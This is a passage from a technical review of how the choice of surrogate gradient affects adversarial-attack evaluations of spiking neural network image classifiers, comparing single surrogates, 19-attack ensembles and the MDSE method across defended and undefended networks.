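Gygax and Zenke also tested whether the surrogate gradient is the true gradient of some other, smoother loss. If it were, integrating it around a closed loop would give zero, but the result was not zero. An attacker who follows a surrogate gradient is therefore not ascending any fixed function, and has no guarantee that more steps will lead to a maximum.

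Theory gives no correct width for a deterministic neuron either. Gygax and Zenke analyze a single neuron that fires at random, with a probability that rises smoothly around the threshold. They show that the surrogate equals the exact slope of the neuron's average output if the surrogate's shape matches the neuron's noise. Without the noise, the matching surrogate becomes infinitely narrow, so it is again zero everywhere except at the threshold. They note that training becomes unstable and performs poorly as the surrogate approaches this limit.

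Except in that extreme case, networks can be trained successfully with many different surrogate shapes. Neftci and colleagues noted this, and the title of Zenke and Vogels (2021), *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning*, later reflected it. One reason is that the weights can adapt during training to a surrogate that is inaccurate for some neurons, whereas an attacker can't change the weights. High accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that the same surrogate can find adversarial images, and Xu and colleagues found that attack success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate.

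Some defences widen the gap between training and attack. *MPD-SGR* (2025) trains a spiking network so that fewer membrane potentials fall within the range where the surrogate gradient is non-zero. This may bring real robustness, because a neuron far from its threshold needs a larger change in input to change its output. But it also moves neurons towards the case in the first row of the two-neuron table, where an attack with the same surrogate would stall even if the network were not robust. An evaluator has to repeat the attack with wider surrogates to separate the two effects.

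*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) links the robustness of one family of spiking networks to sparse gradients, meaning that few pixels have a non-zero gradient. It cites a theoretical result that the gap between vulnerability to attacks and vulnerability to random noise grows with the number of non-zero entries. This count is weak evidence of robustness when the gradient comes from a surrogate, here one based on the arctangent, because it depends on the surrogate as well as the network. The true gradient of Goodfellow's staircase network has only zero entries, yet that network is as easy to fool as the underlying undefended one.

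## How much does the choice of surrogate gradient change the measured robustness of a spiking network?

Xu and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on the surrogate by running APGD several times on the same trained spiking networks, changing only the surrogate in the backward pass.

They compared seven surrogates. The table gives the usual form of each for a neuron with a threshold of 1, where $d$ is the distance of the membrane potential from the threshold, and σ, β, k and γ set the width or height.

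| Surrogate | Slope at distance $d$ |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $e^{-d}/(1+e^{-d})^2$ |
| Erfc (a Gaussian bell) | $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ |
| Arctangent | $1/(1+\pi^2 d^2)$ |
| Piecewise linear (a triangle) | $\max(0,\,1-d)$ |
| Fast sigmoid | $1/(1+\beta d)^2$ |
| Piecewise exponential | $k\,e^{-\beta d}$ |
| Rectangle | $1/\gamma$ if $d<\gamma/2$, otherwise 0 |

Three of the formulas printed in *Attacking the Spike* differ from those in the table. Its fast sigmoid has an extra 1 in the denominator, which the original source, *SuperSpike* (Zenke and Ganguli, 2017), does not have. Its triangle peaks at a potential of zero instead of at the threshold. Its piecewise exponential is inverted, so the slope grows with distance from the threshold, whereas the code of snnTorch, a software library for spiking networks, has the form in the table. This last difference is probably only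 a misprint, because the piecewise exponential produced the best attack on ImageNet, which would be unlikely if it gave the steepest slopes to the neurons furthest from the threshold.

### Undefended networks

Xu and colleagues first tested networks with no defence. Two were VGG-16 networks, which are plain stacks of layers. One was trained directly on spikes, and the other started from the weights of an ordinary network. The rest were ResNets, whose shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. SEW-ResNet is a spiking ResNet that adds spikes together where a shortcut rejoins the main path. The attacks used 1,000 correctly classified images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from ImageNet. The table shows attack success rates in per cent at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

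| Surrogate | Converted VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Direct VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Direct VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | SEW-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SEW-ResNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1 | 94.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Piecewise linear | 93.5 | 89.9 | 98.2 | 93.0 | 99.9 |
| Erfc | 93.1 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 92.2 | 99.8 |
| Rectangle | 90.2 | 75.1 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 94.8 |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 | 83.0 | 99.9 |
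| Sigmoid | 41.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 64.3 | 99.9 |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8 | 19.6 | 29.5 | 85.9 | 100.0 |

The directly trained VGG-16 has a clean accuracy of 89.2% on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who attacked it with the fast sigmoid would report a robust accuracy of about 74%, which would be remarkable for a network with no defence. With the arctangent, the same attack on the same network leaves about 5%. (The paper's running text gives the arctangent's success rate as 64.6%, but the table's 94.6% must be right, because the rate had already reached 91.3% at a smaller budget.)

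A larger budget barely helped the fast sigmoid. On the CIFAR-100 version of this network, raising the budget fivefold, from 0.0062 to 0.031, increased the fast sigmoid's success rate from 17.8% to 19.7% and the arctangent's from 61.8% to 99.0%.

The arctangent was the best surrogate overall for attacking undefended networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.031, its success rate was within a percentage point of the highest on every one of them. The piecewise exponential did better on ImageNet, which is easier to see at the smallest budget, where fewer attacks succeed. At that budget, it succeeded on 81.2% of images for SEW-ResNet and 70.4% for a plain spiking ResNet, compared with 79.7% and 67.8% for the arctangent and only 43.8% and 35.1% for the rectangle.

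The piecewise exponential is the best surrogate on ImageNet but among the worst on CIFAR. This may be due to the networks' architecture, though Xu and colleagues describe it as a difference between datasets. Both ImageNet networks were ResNets, and the piecewise exponential also did fairly well on the CIFAR ResNets (85.9% on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% on CIFAR-100). It did very badly only on the VGG networks. A ResNet's shortcuts may help by letting the gradient bypass some of the spiking layers, so that it passes through fewer surrogate derivatives. Nobody seems to have tested this by attacking a VGG and a ResNet on the same dataset with everything else equal.

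### Networks trained to resist attack

An undefended network is easy to break, so a reasonably good surrogate may be enough. Defended networks are a harder test, and Xu and colleagues trained spiking networks with four methods:

- Diffusion-augmented training uses an image generator to make extra training images, ten million of them for CIFAR-10. It penalises the network for giving different outputs on the original and altered versions of an image.
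- Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops PGD soon after the network first misclassifies an image, so the network trains on milder changes.
- *HIRE-SNN* splits the time steps into two periods and updates a small adversarial change to the image after each one. This adds no training time.
- Temporal Information Concentration (TIC) pushes the loss at every time step towards a fixed value, to control how much information each step carries. Xu and colleagues group it with adversarial training, although the loss they give for it involves no adversarial images.

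The next table shows the weakest and strongest surrogates for each network, again with APGD at 0.031. The last column converts these rates into robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues used an eighth surrogate, STDB, only on the HIRE-SNN networks.

| Training and data | Clean accuracy | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Robust accuracy, weakest to strongest surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | 66.8% | 34.1% (fast sigmoid) | 56.0% (rectangle) | 44.0% to 29.4% |
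| Diffusion, CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 44.8% (fast sigmoid) | 64.3% (arctangent) | 22.6% to 14.6% |
| FAT, CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 54.6% (piecewise exponential) | 73.2% (sigmoid) | 33.2% to 19.6% |
| FAT, CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 82.2% (fast sigmoid) | 90.6% (piecewise linear, erfc) | 7.3% to 3.8% |
| HIRE-SNN, CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 31.3% (piecewise exponential) | 98.5% (STDB) | 61.1% to 1.3% |
| HIRE-SNN, CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | 26.2% (piecewise exponential) | 95.9% (piecewise linear) | 48.8% to 2.7% |
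| TIC, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 99.7% (fast sigmoid) | 100% (all others) | 0.3% to 0% |
| TIC, CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 99.1% (fast sigmoid) | 100% (four surrogates) | 0.6% to 0% |

The surrogate can change which defence looks best. If an evaluator attacked all four CIFAR-10 networks with the piecewise exponential, HIRE-SNN would come first with a robust accuracy of 61%, ahead of diffusion-augmented training with 40% and FAT with 33%. With the strongest surrogate for each network, diffusion-augmented training leads with 29%, FAT has 20%, and HIRE-SNN has about 1%. The first ranking would therefore be badly wrong about these networks. Even the second is a poor guide to which training method is better, because the networks also differ in layout and number of time steps.

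HIRE-SNN reported 7.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a VGG-11 under seven-step PGD at 8/255. Xu and colleagues also trained a VGG-11 with HIRE-SNN on CIFAR-100, and their strongest surrogate reduced its accuracy to about 3%. An evaluator who repeated the original test with more steps and a newer attack, but used the piecewise exponential surrogate, would have measured 49%. That is much further from the truth than the original 7.5%, yet the evaluator would have concluded that HIRE-SNN had underestimated the network's robustness.

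TIC shows the opposite case. Its networks had the highest clean accuracy of the four, and every surrogate broke them almost completely.

The attack algorithm also affects measured robustness. With the arctangent surrogate on the diffusion-augmented CIFAR-10 network, PGD broke 38.0% of images and APGD broke 55.4%, both in 40 steps. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst surrogates under APGD. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so the difference between the rectangle's 56.0% and the sigmoid's 55.5% on this network is within sampling error.

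### Is it enough to reuse the training surrogate?

Reusing the training surrogate, the attacker's default, seems to work well on undefended networks. According to the review *Direct training high-performance deep spiking neural networks*, SEW-ResNet trains with the arctangent. Attacks on it using the arctangent broke 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.0% for the best surrogate. Xu and colleagues cite the same source for both the direct VGG-16 and erfc, so that network may have been trained with erfc. If it was, reusing the training surrogate broke 4 percentage points fewer images than using the arctangent.

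The default did much worse on HIRE-SNN, though it is not entirely clear what the default is. Xu and colleagues' eighth surrogate, spike timing dependent backpropagation (STDB), comes from Rathi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Deep Spiking Neural Networks with Hybrid Conversion*. Its slope is

$$\alpha\, e^{-\beta\,\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the number of time steps since the neuron last fired. The membrane potential does not appear in it at all. HIRE-SNN describes its training as STDB-based, but the surrogate in its equations is a triangle in the membrane potential:

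$$\gamma \max(0,\; 1-|z|), \qquad z = \frac{u}{V_{th}} - 1.$$

On CIFAR-10, STDB was the strongest of the eight surrogates at 98.5%. On CIFAR-100 it came sixth at 68.0%, almost 28 points behind the piecewise linear surrogate, which was the strongest. If HIRE-SNN really trained with the triangle, the closest match in the comparison is the piecewise linear surrogate, which reached only 80.7% on CIFAR-10, about 18 points behind STDB. So whichever of the two was the training surrogate, reusing it in the attack would have made one of these networks look considerably more robust than it was.

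With STDB, a silent neuron just below its threshold can get almost no gradient, though it may be the neuron that a small change to the image could most easily set off. Rathi and colleagues' algorithm treats a neuron that has not fired yet as having last fired 1,000 steps ago. With their illustrative settings of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the surrogate slope for that neuron is about 0.00001. This weakness may explain the CIFAR-100 result, but that is a guess.

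### Why the results differ so much

The two-neuron example showed that a surrogate can be too narrow or too wide for a particular neuron. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same problem for whole layers during training. If the threshold is small, the potentials are close together and a surrogate of fixed width covers nearly all of them, so gradients flow even through neurons that are far from firing relative to the layer's range of potentials. If the threshold is large, the same surrogate covers only a small part of the distribution, and most of the gradient disappears. Dividing the potential by the threshold corrects the width but makes the gradient's size depend on the threshold.

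The surrogate's shape matters for an attack because the attack can change the spikes of only some neurons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the neurons near their thresholds set the upper limit on how strong an attack can be. A good surrogate has to give those neurons most of the weight. With a threshold of 1, the sigmoid hardly does this, because it gives a neuron at a potential of zero 79% of the slope it gives a neuron exactly at the threshold, compared with 9% for the arctangent.

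The sigmoid did far worse than the fast sigmoid on the converted VGG-16 (41.7% against 83.5%) but far better on the direct one (78.8% against 17.4%). The surrogate's width alone could explain both results only if the right width differed between the two networks. It may well differ, since the networks got their weights and thresholds in different ways.

Any mismatch in the surrogate gradient gets worse with depth. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies the chain rule to sigmoids of different slopes and finds that the wrong slope changes the gradient's direction as well as its size, and that the error accumulates towards the early layers. The problem is worst for an attacker, because the gradient must be propagated back through every layer to the pixels.

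The height of the surrogate can affect even attacks like PGD, which use only the sign of the final gradient. If every path from a pixel to the loss passed through the same number of spiking neurons, doubling all the slopes would multiply the whole gradient by a positive constant and its sign would not change. But the backpropagation rule in Xu and colleagues' paper also sends errors back through the reset, from one time step to the previous one, and each such step multiplies in another surrogate slope. A taller surrogate therefore gives paths through the reset more weight relative to other paths. The arctangent surrogate peaks at 1 and the sigmoid at 0.25, so for a neuron at its threshold, one extra pass through the reset carries four times as much weight with the arctangent.

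### Why training is less sensitive

In Zenke and Vogels's experiments, training worked with a wide range of surrogate gradients. They trained small spiking networks to sort artificial spike patterns into ten classes, using three surrogate shapes and many combinations of steepness and learning rate for each. All three shapes reached about the same best accuracy, although two did so over a narrower range of steepness. But with a constant slope, which the straight-through estimator uses, the network did about as badly as one with no hidden layer.

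However, a surrogate with a very tall peak made training worse when gradients flowed through the reset or through recurrent connections, in some cases leaving performance no better than chance. So training is sensitive to the surrogate in some of the same ways as an attack, even though the weights can adapt to the surrogate during training.

The two studies' results may also differ partly because the researchers chose their settings differently. Zenke and Vogels compared each shape at its best steepness. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) trained spiking networks for control tasks and found that a moderate steepness gave the fastest and most stable learning for each of three shapes. Xu and colleagues report a single result per shape for each network and attack, and their formulas for the sigmoid, arctangent and fast sigmoid have no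 adjustable width.

*Stabilizing Spiking Neuron Training* (2022) writes a surrogate as $\gamma f(\beta v)$, with shape $f$, sharpness $\beta$ and height $\gamma$. Xu and colleagues' comparison changes all three at once, which makes it hard to tell what the best surrogates have in common. The fast sigmoid's 17.4% may therefore not be typical of fast sigmoids, and a sharper one might do as well as the arctangent. Testing this would require attacking the same network with each shape at a range of sharpnesses and heights.

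Tuning could close the gaps between the surrogate shapes, but the 98.5% success rate against HIRE-SNN on CIFAR-10 would still be a lower bound on what the best attack can achieve. No single surrogate did best on every network, so Xu and colleagues then built an attack that chooses among several surrogates at each step.

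## How is an attack built from several surrogate gradients?

An attacker who does not know which surrogate gradient suits a network can try several. Özdenizci and Legenstein run up to 19 attacks on each image, using a different backward pass for each attack, and count the image as robust only if every attack fails. Xu and colleagues run one attack, Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation (MDSE), which can switch surrogates at every step.

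### The 19 attacks

All 19 attacks use the real spiking network in the forward pass. In the backward pass, 16 of them use a surrogate gradient with one of three shapes. In the table, $d$ is the distance of the membrane potential from the threshold.

| Shape | Slope at distance $d$ | Settings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | $\max(0,\; w-d)/w^2$ | $w$ = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| Exponential | $h\,e^{-sd}$ | $h$ = 0.3 or 1, each with $s$ = 0.5, 1, 2 | 6 |
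| Rectangle | $1/w$ if $d < w/2$, otherwise 0 | $w$ = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 5 |

The networks in these tests were trained with the triangle surrogate of width 1, so the set includes the one an attacker would use by default. The exponential surrogate is never zero, so even a neuron far from its threshold passes on some of the error.

The other three attacks use different backward passes:

- The straight-through estimator gives every neuron a slope of 1 at every time step.
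- Backward pass through rate (BPTR) treats a neuron's whole spike train as one number, its average firing rate. The error passes straight through a neuron that fired at least once and stops at a neuron that stayed silent. It does not travel back through time.
- The ReLU substitute replaces each spiking neuron with a ReLU in the backward pass, as some of the earliest attacks on spiking networks did.

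The evaluator first chooses an attack algorithm, such as FGSM or PGD, and a budget. Each image that the network classifies correctly then goes through the same procedure:

1. Run the algorithm with the first backward pass.
2. Feed the altered image to the real network. If the network misclassifies it, record the image as broken and go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, return to the original image and repeat with the next backward pass.
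4. If all 19 attacks fail, count the image as robust.

For $N$ test images $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, let $x_n^{(0)}$ be the original image and $x_n^{(m)}$ the result of attack $m$. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\prod_{m=0}^{19}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_n^{(m)}) = y_n\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the network $f$ gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, so one wrong answer makes the product zero.

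### Why the union is stronger than its best member

Suppose a network classifies six images correctly, and an evaluator attacks each one with three surrogates.

| Image | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 2 | broken | holds | holds | broken |
| 3 | broken | holds | broken | broken |
| 4 | holds | broken | holds | broken |
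| 5 | holds | broken | holds | broken |
| 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 50% | 67% | 17% |

Surrogates A and B look equally strong, but they break mostly different images, so together they break every image except image 6. C breaks two images but adds nothing, because A already breaks both. A surrogate that broke only image 6 would look the weakest, but adding it to A and B would reduce the robust accuracy to zero.

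The pooled figure is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, even if the evaluator adds attacks after seeing the results. On a network with random inputs, however, each extra run also adds a chance of a false success. Comparing two defences requires the same attack effort against both.

### The effect on five networks

Özdenizci and Legenstein tested the ensemble on SNN-RAT, a defence that Jianhao Ding and colleagues published in 2022. SNN-RAT combines single-step adversarial training with a constraint on the weights that limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. Özdenizci and Legenstein compared it with spiking networks that they had converted from ordinary networks. One ordinary network was trained normally, and the others had three kinds of adversarial training. The standard kind uses only attack images. TRADES also penalises differences between the outputs for the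 original and the altered image, and MART puts most of that penalty on images that are hard for the network to classify.

The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, against FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. All five networks have the VGG-11 layout and run for eight time steps.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Training surrogate | Best single attack | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNN-RAT | 90.74 | 45.01 | 36.91 (exponential, $h$ = 0.3, $s$ = 1) | 32.80 |
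| Converted, normal training | 93.53 | 28.16 | 19.62 (triangle, $w$ = 0.5) | 15.71 |
| Converted, standard adversarial | 92.14 | 53.61 | 39.25 (triangle, $w$ = 0.5) | 33.94 |
| Converted, TRADES | 91.39 | 71.50 | 46.68 (BPTR) | 41.42 |
| Converted, MART | 91.47 | 62.16 | 50.16 (triangle, $w$ = 0.25) | 44.39 |

With the training surrogate, the converted network with standard adversarial training leads SNN-RAT by 8.6 percentage points. The lead shrinks to 2.3 points with the best single attack on each network and to 1.1 with all 19 attacks, which is close to sampling error on 10,000 images. The TRADES network's lead over SNN-RAT falls from 26.5 points to 8.6 but remains clear. MART is also ahead of TRADES under the ensemble, although TRADES had looked better by 9 points.

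These FGSM attacks had no random starting point, so repeating one would have produced the same image. The gain from pooling must therefore come from the different backward passes, not from extra tries.

An attack that is nearly useless on one network can be the strongest on another. The triangular surrogate of width 0.25 left SNN-RAT with 90.15% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy, but was the strongest single attack on the MART network. Width 0.5 left SNN-RAT with 82.20% and was the strongest on two of the converted networks. Differences in the neurons' thresholds may explain these results. SNN-RAT's neurons have a threshold of 1, whereas the converted networks learned theirs, with a lower limit of 0.03. If the learned thresholds are small, the potentials probably lie closer to them, so a narrow surrogate gives more of the relevant neurons a nonzero gradient.

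The height of a surrogate gradient matters too. The exponential surrogates come in pairs that differ only by a constant factor. For $s$ = 0.5, SNN-RAT kept 48.94% accuracy when attacked with the lower surrogate and 62.73% with the taller one. A constant factor can change an FGSM attack on a VGG network only through the reset, so this difference is good evidence that the paths through the reset affect attacks in practice.

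### Re-testing SNN-RAT with stronger attacks

SNN-RAT's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.16% under seven-step PGD at 8/255. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced that figure with the training surrogate, but accuracy fell to 13.47% when they ran the same attack with all 19 backward passes. On CIFAR-100, where the network had a different layout, accuracy fell from the published 11.31% to 7.76%.

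They then replaced PGD with stronger algorithms. Targeted APGD pushes an image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn until one attempt succeeds. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Every row uses the full ensemble.

| Algorithm | SNN-RAT | Converted, standard adversarial | Converted, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 13.47 | 15.98 | 23.63 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 10.06 | 13.18 | 19.65 |
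| PGD, 40 steps | 9.45 | 12.67 | 19.20 |
| APGD | 9.07 | 10.05 | 17.63 |
| Targeted APGD | 7.69 | 9.19 | 16.11 |

SNN-RAT's robust accuracy is at most 7.69%, about a third of the published figure. Adding backward passes accounts for 7.7 points of the drop, and the stronger algorithms account for another 5.8. Some of the 7.7 points may have come from repetition. PGD usually starts from a random point, so 19 runs would break more images than one even if they all used the same surrogate. Running the training surrogate 19 times from different starting points would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of using different surrogates.

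The ensemble also reverses a comparison between spiking and ordinary networks. Under 20-step PGD, the ordinary TRADES network had 32.94% robust accuracy. The spiking network made from it had 62.03% when attacked with the training surrogate, which made conversion seem to nearly double the robustness, but only 19.65% when attacked with all 19 backward passes. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the ordinary network was tested with a single PGD attack. But Croce and Hein's standard set of attacks reduced its accuracy only to 27.62%, which is still higher than the spiking network's. Özdenizci and Legenstein themselves found no white-box advantage for spiking networks.

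### Where the converted networks get their robustness

Multi-step adversarial training of a spiking network takes a lot of computation because every attack step requires backpropagation through time. Özdenizci and Legenstein instead do the multi-step training on an ordinary network, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 2/255. They then convert the trained network into a spiking network and fine-tune its weights and thresholds together for 60 epochs, using single-step attacks.

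Most of the robustness comes from the copied weights. Under the 20-step PGD ensemble at 8/255, a network that started from normally trained weights kept 0.74% accuracy, compared with 13.18% for one that started from standard adversarial training. The second network still kept 10.03% when the fine-tuning used no attack images. A spiking network trained from scratch with the same fine-tuning objective kept 6.70%. The highest figure, 26.90%, came from an ordinary network trained at the larger budget of 8/255, with a heavier penalty during fine-tuning.

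Özdenizci and Legenstein suggest that direct adversarial training biases a network towards the surrogate it trained with, which leaves it vulnerable to attacks that use another. The FGSM results don't show that this problem is specific to direct training. When the attack used the full ensemble instead of the training surrogate alone, SNN-RAT lost another 12 points, while the converted TRADES network lost another 30.

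### Choosing a surrogate at each step

MDSE starts each step by computing a gradient with every surrogate in a set $U$. It tries the step that each gradient suggests and keeps the one that raises the loss most. For a single network, with step size $\eta$ and $g_u$ for the gradient computed with surrogate $u$, the rule is

$$u_i = \arg\max_{u \in U}\; L\big(x_i + \eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_u(x_i))\big).$$

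MDSE can find adversarial images that no fixed surrogate would find, for example when one surrogate works well far from the decision boundary and another works well close to it. But it compares surrogates only by the loss after the next step. Suppose surrogate A raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.4, after which every surrogate stalls, while B raises it to 1.2 and would reach 3.0 in later steps. MDSE takes A's step and fails, whereas an ensemble of separate attacks succeeds because it includes the complete run with B, so neither method is certain to do at least as well as the other.

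MDSE can also attack several networks at once by adding their gradients, with weights that it adjusts at every step. Xu and colleagues tested it on pairs of networks and counted a success only if the same image fooled both. Against a spiking VGG-16 paired with a vision transformer, an image classifier with a very different design, MDSE succeeded on 97.8% of CIFAR-10 images. APGD succeeded on 6.4%, but it built each image using only one of the two networks, so the 91.4-point gap is weak evidence about surrogates.

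Comparing MDSE with one surrogate to MDSE with several is more informative. The table shows success rates in per cent on pairs of defended spiking networks. "Diffusion" means diffusion-augmented training.

| Pair | CIFAR-10, one | CIFAR-10, several | CIFAR-100, one | CIFAR-100, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT and HIRE-SNN | 22.6 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Diffusion and HIRE-SNN | 21.4 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
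| TIC and HIRE-SNN | 66.4 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion and FAT | 23.2 | 29.7 | 37.4 | 41.0 |
| FAT and TIC | 23.8 | 27.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| Diffusion and TIC | 22.2 | 25.4 | 35.8 | 38.5 |

Attacks with several surrogates did better than attacks with one on every pair, but the gain exceeded 7 points on only two pairs, both of which include the CIFAR-10 HIRE-SNN network. The single surrogate appears to have been the arctangent, which was a poor choice for that network. In 40-step PGD attacks on that network alone, the arctangent succeeded on 66.7% of images and STDB on 96.4%. The gains were smaller with the CIFAR-100 HIRE-SNN network, where the arctangent was within 0.1 points of the best surrogate.

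In eight of the other ten comparisons, combining the networks' gradients helped more than adding surrogates. For the diffusion and TIC networks on CIFAR-10, for example, the best attack built from only one network fooled both on 8.6% of images. Attacking both together with one surrogate raised this to 22.2%, and adding surrogates raised it to 25.4%. The exceptions were diffusion and FAT on CIFAR-10, where combining gradients added 1.0 percentage point and adding surrogates added 6.5, and TIC and HIRE-SNN on CIFAR-100, where combining gradients added 3.9 points and adding surrogates added 6.4. Xu and colleagues also chose the surrogates to suit each network and reported the best of several combinations, so part of the gain from adding surrogates may come from that wider search.

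In this literature, "ensemble" can mean a group of networks or a group of attacks on one network. Xu and colleagues use the first meaning and argue that an attack should count as successful only if it fools every network, because one weak network would otherwise inflate the success rate. They cite Özdenizci and Legenstein as an example of the looser rule, but the objection doesn't apply to them because they pool attacks on a single network.

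### A smaller ensemble for a defence that flattens gradients

Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, use four attacks and the same scoring rule. Three of the attacks use surrogates: a triangle of width 1, a sigmoid with sharpness 4 and an arctangent with sharpness 2. The fourth is rate gradient approximation (RGA), a published attack on spiking networks that estimates the gradient from firing rates. (The formula they print for the sigmoid surrogate is the sigmoid itself and not its slope, which is probably a misprint.)

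Their defence trains a network to have small gradients, so it badly needs a test for gradient masking. The idea comes from comparing random changes with adversarial ones. Let $g$ be the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the pixels. For a small budget ε, the average squared change in that probability under random noise, $\rho_{rand}$, and the largest squared change, $\rho_{adv}$, are approximately

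$$\rho_{rand} \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\sum_i g_i^2, \qquad \rho_{adv} \approx \epsilon^2\Big(\sum_i |g_i|\Big)^2,$$

and it follows that

$$3 \;\le\; \frac{\rho_{adv}}{\rho_{rand}} \;\le\; 3\,\lVert g\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $g$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ratio could reach 9,216. With only ten non-zero entries it could not exceed 30. The argument requires a differentiable function, and Liu and colleagues meet that condition by treating the surrogate gradient as the true one. The result is therefore a reason to try the defence and not a guarantee for a real spiking network.

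Counting non-zero entries is impractical during training, so they penalise the sum of their absolute values, which they estimate as

$$\frac{\big|f_y(x + h\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)) - f_y(x)\big|}{h}, \qquad h = 0.01.$$

Here $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The penalty measures a real change in the network's output, which is a strength of the defence, but it measures that change only in the direction given by the training surrogate. Training could lower the penalty by making the network stable in that direction while leaving it easy to fool in others. Attacks with different surrogates would be more likely to expose this.

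The defence held up fairly well. Combined with adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 VGG-11, it kept 21.91% accuracy under ten-step APGD at 8/255, compared with 10.36% for adversarial training alone and 3.26% for a retrained SNN-RAT. Its clean accuracy was about 4 points lower than that of adversarial training alone.

An ensemble of four attacks reduced the retrained SNN-RAT's accuracy to 6.41% with 50-step PGD, while an ensemble of 19 reduced the original SNN-RAT's accuracy to 9.45% with 40-step PGD. The networks differ, so these figures don't prove that the smaller ensemble is stronger. But the smaller ensemble includes three backward passes that the larger one lacks, and these may succeed on images where the larger one fails.

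### The same 19 attacks on sparse networks

In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) applied the 19-attack ensemble to spiking networks with most of their weights removed. They pruned an adversarially trained ordinary network, converted it to a spiking network and fine-tuned it, then compared the result with an equally sparse spiking network adversarially trained from scratch. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under FGSM at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 VGG-16 networks with 90% of their weights removed.

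| Network | Training surrogate | Best single attack | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, random connections | 38.79 | 34.29 | 27.8 |
| From scratch, connections from the pruned network | 38.30 | 33.61 | 26.5 |
| Converted | 54.81 | 50.40 | 41.1 |

The exponential surrogate with $h$ = 0.3 and $s$ = 2 was the best single attack on all three networks, and adding the other 18 lowered robust accuracy by a further 6 to 9 points. The converted network stayed ahead of the first network here, by 16.0 points with the training surrogate and 13.3 with the ensemble. Under APGD, the converted network kept 21.1% accuracy and the other two each kept less than 9%.

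Schmolli and colleagues also compared the ensemble with RGA on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. At 4/255, a converted network with 90% of its weights removed kept 15.7% accuracy under RGA and 9.2% under the ensemble, both using ten-step PGD. Even the single-step ensemble reduced accuracy more than ten-step RGA did, to 14.7%. But the ensemble combines 19 attacks and RGA is only one, so RGA may still be worth adding as a twentieth.

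### How many attacks are enough?

Each new surrogate tends to add less than the one before. On the diffusion and FAT pair, MDSE succeeded on 23.2% of images with one surrogate, 28.4% with four, 27.6% with five and 29.7% with seven. The dip at five is within sampling error, but it could be real, because an extra surrogate can lead MDSE onto a worse path. By contrast, adding an attack to an ensemble of separate runs never lowers the ensemble's success rate.

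The main reason to stop adding to the ensemble is the computation it requires. With 20-step PGD, the full ensemble needs up to 380 backward passes per image, each through eight time steps. Targeted APGD needs up to 171 separate attacks per image, one for each combination of one of the nine wrong classes and one of the 19 versions of the backward pass. MDSE doesn't reduce the computation per surrogate. With seven surrogates and 40 steps, it takes 280 backward passes, the same as seven separate 40-step attacks, plus the forward passes that compare the candidate steps.

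Running the strongest attack first saves much of this work. Against SNN-RAT under FGSM, the best single attack leaves 36.91% of the test images correctly classified, so the other 18 attacks only have to run on those. An evaluator can find a good order by testing the attacks on a few hundred images. Dropping weak attacks is riskier, because the narrow triangles failed on SNN-RAT but did well on the converted networks. The straight-through estimator is the best candidate for removal, since it lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points on every network in the FGSM table.

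### When the whole ensemble fails together

Running many attacks is less reassuring if they all fail on the same images. The three strongest FGSM attacks on SNN-RAT each failed on 41% to 43% of the images that the network had classified correctly. If these failures were independent, the three attacks together would reduce robust accuracy to about 6.5%. All 19 attacks together reduced it only to 32.80%, so many of the failures were on the same images.

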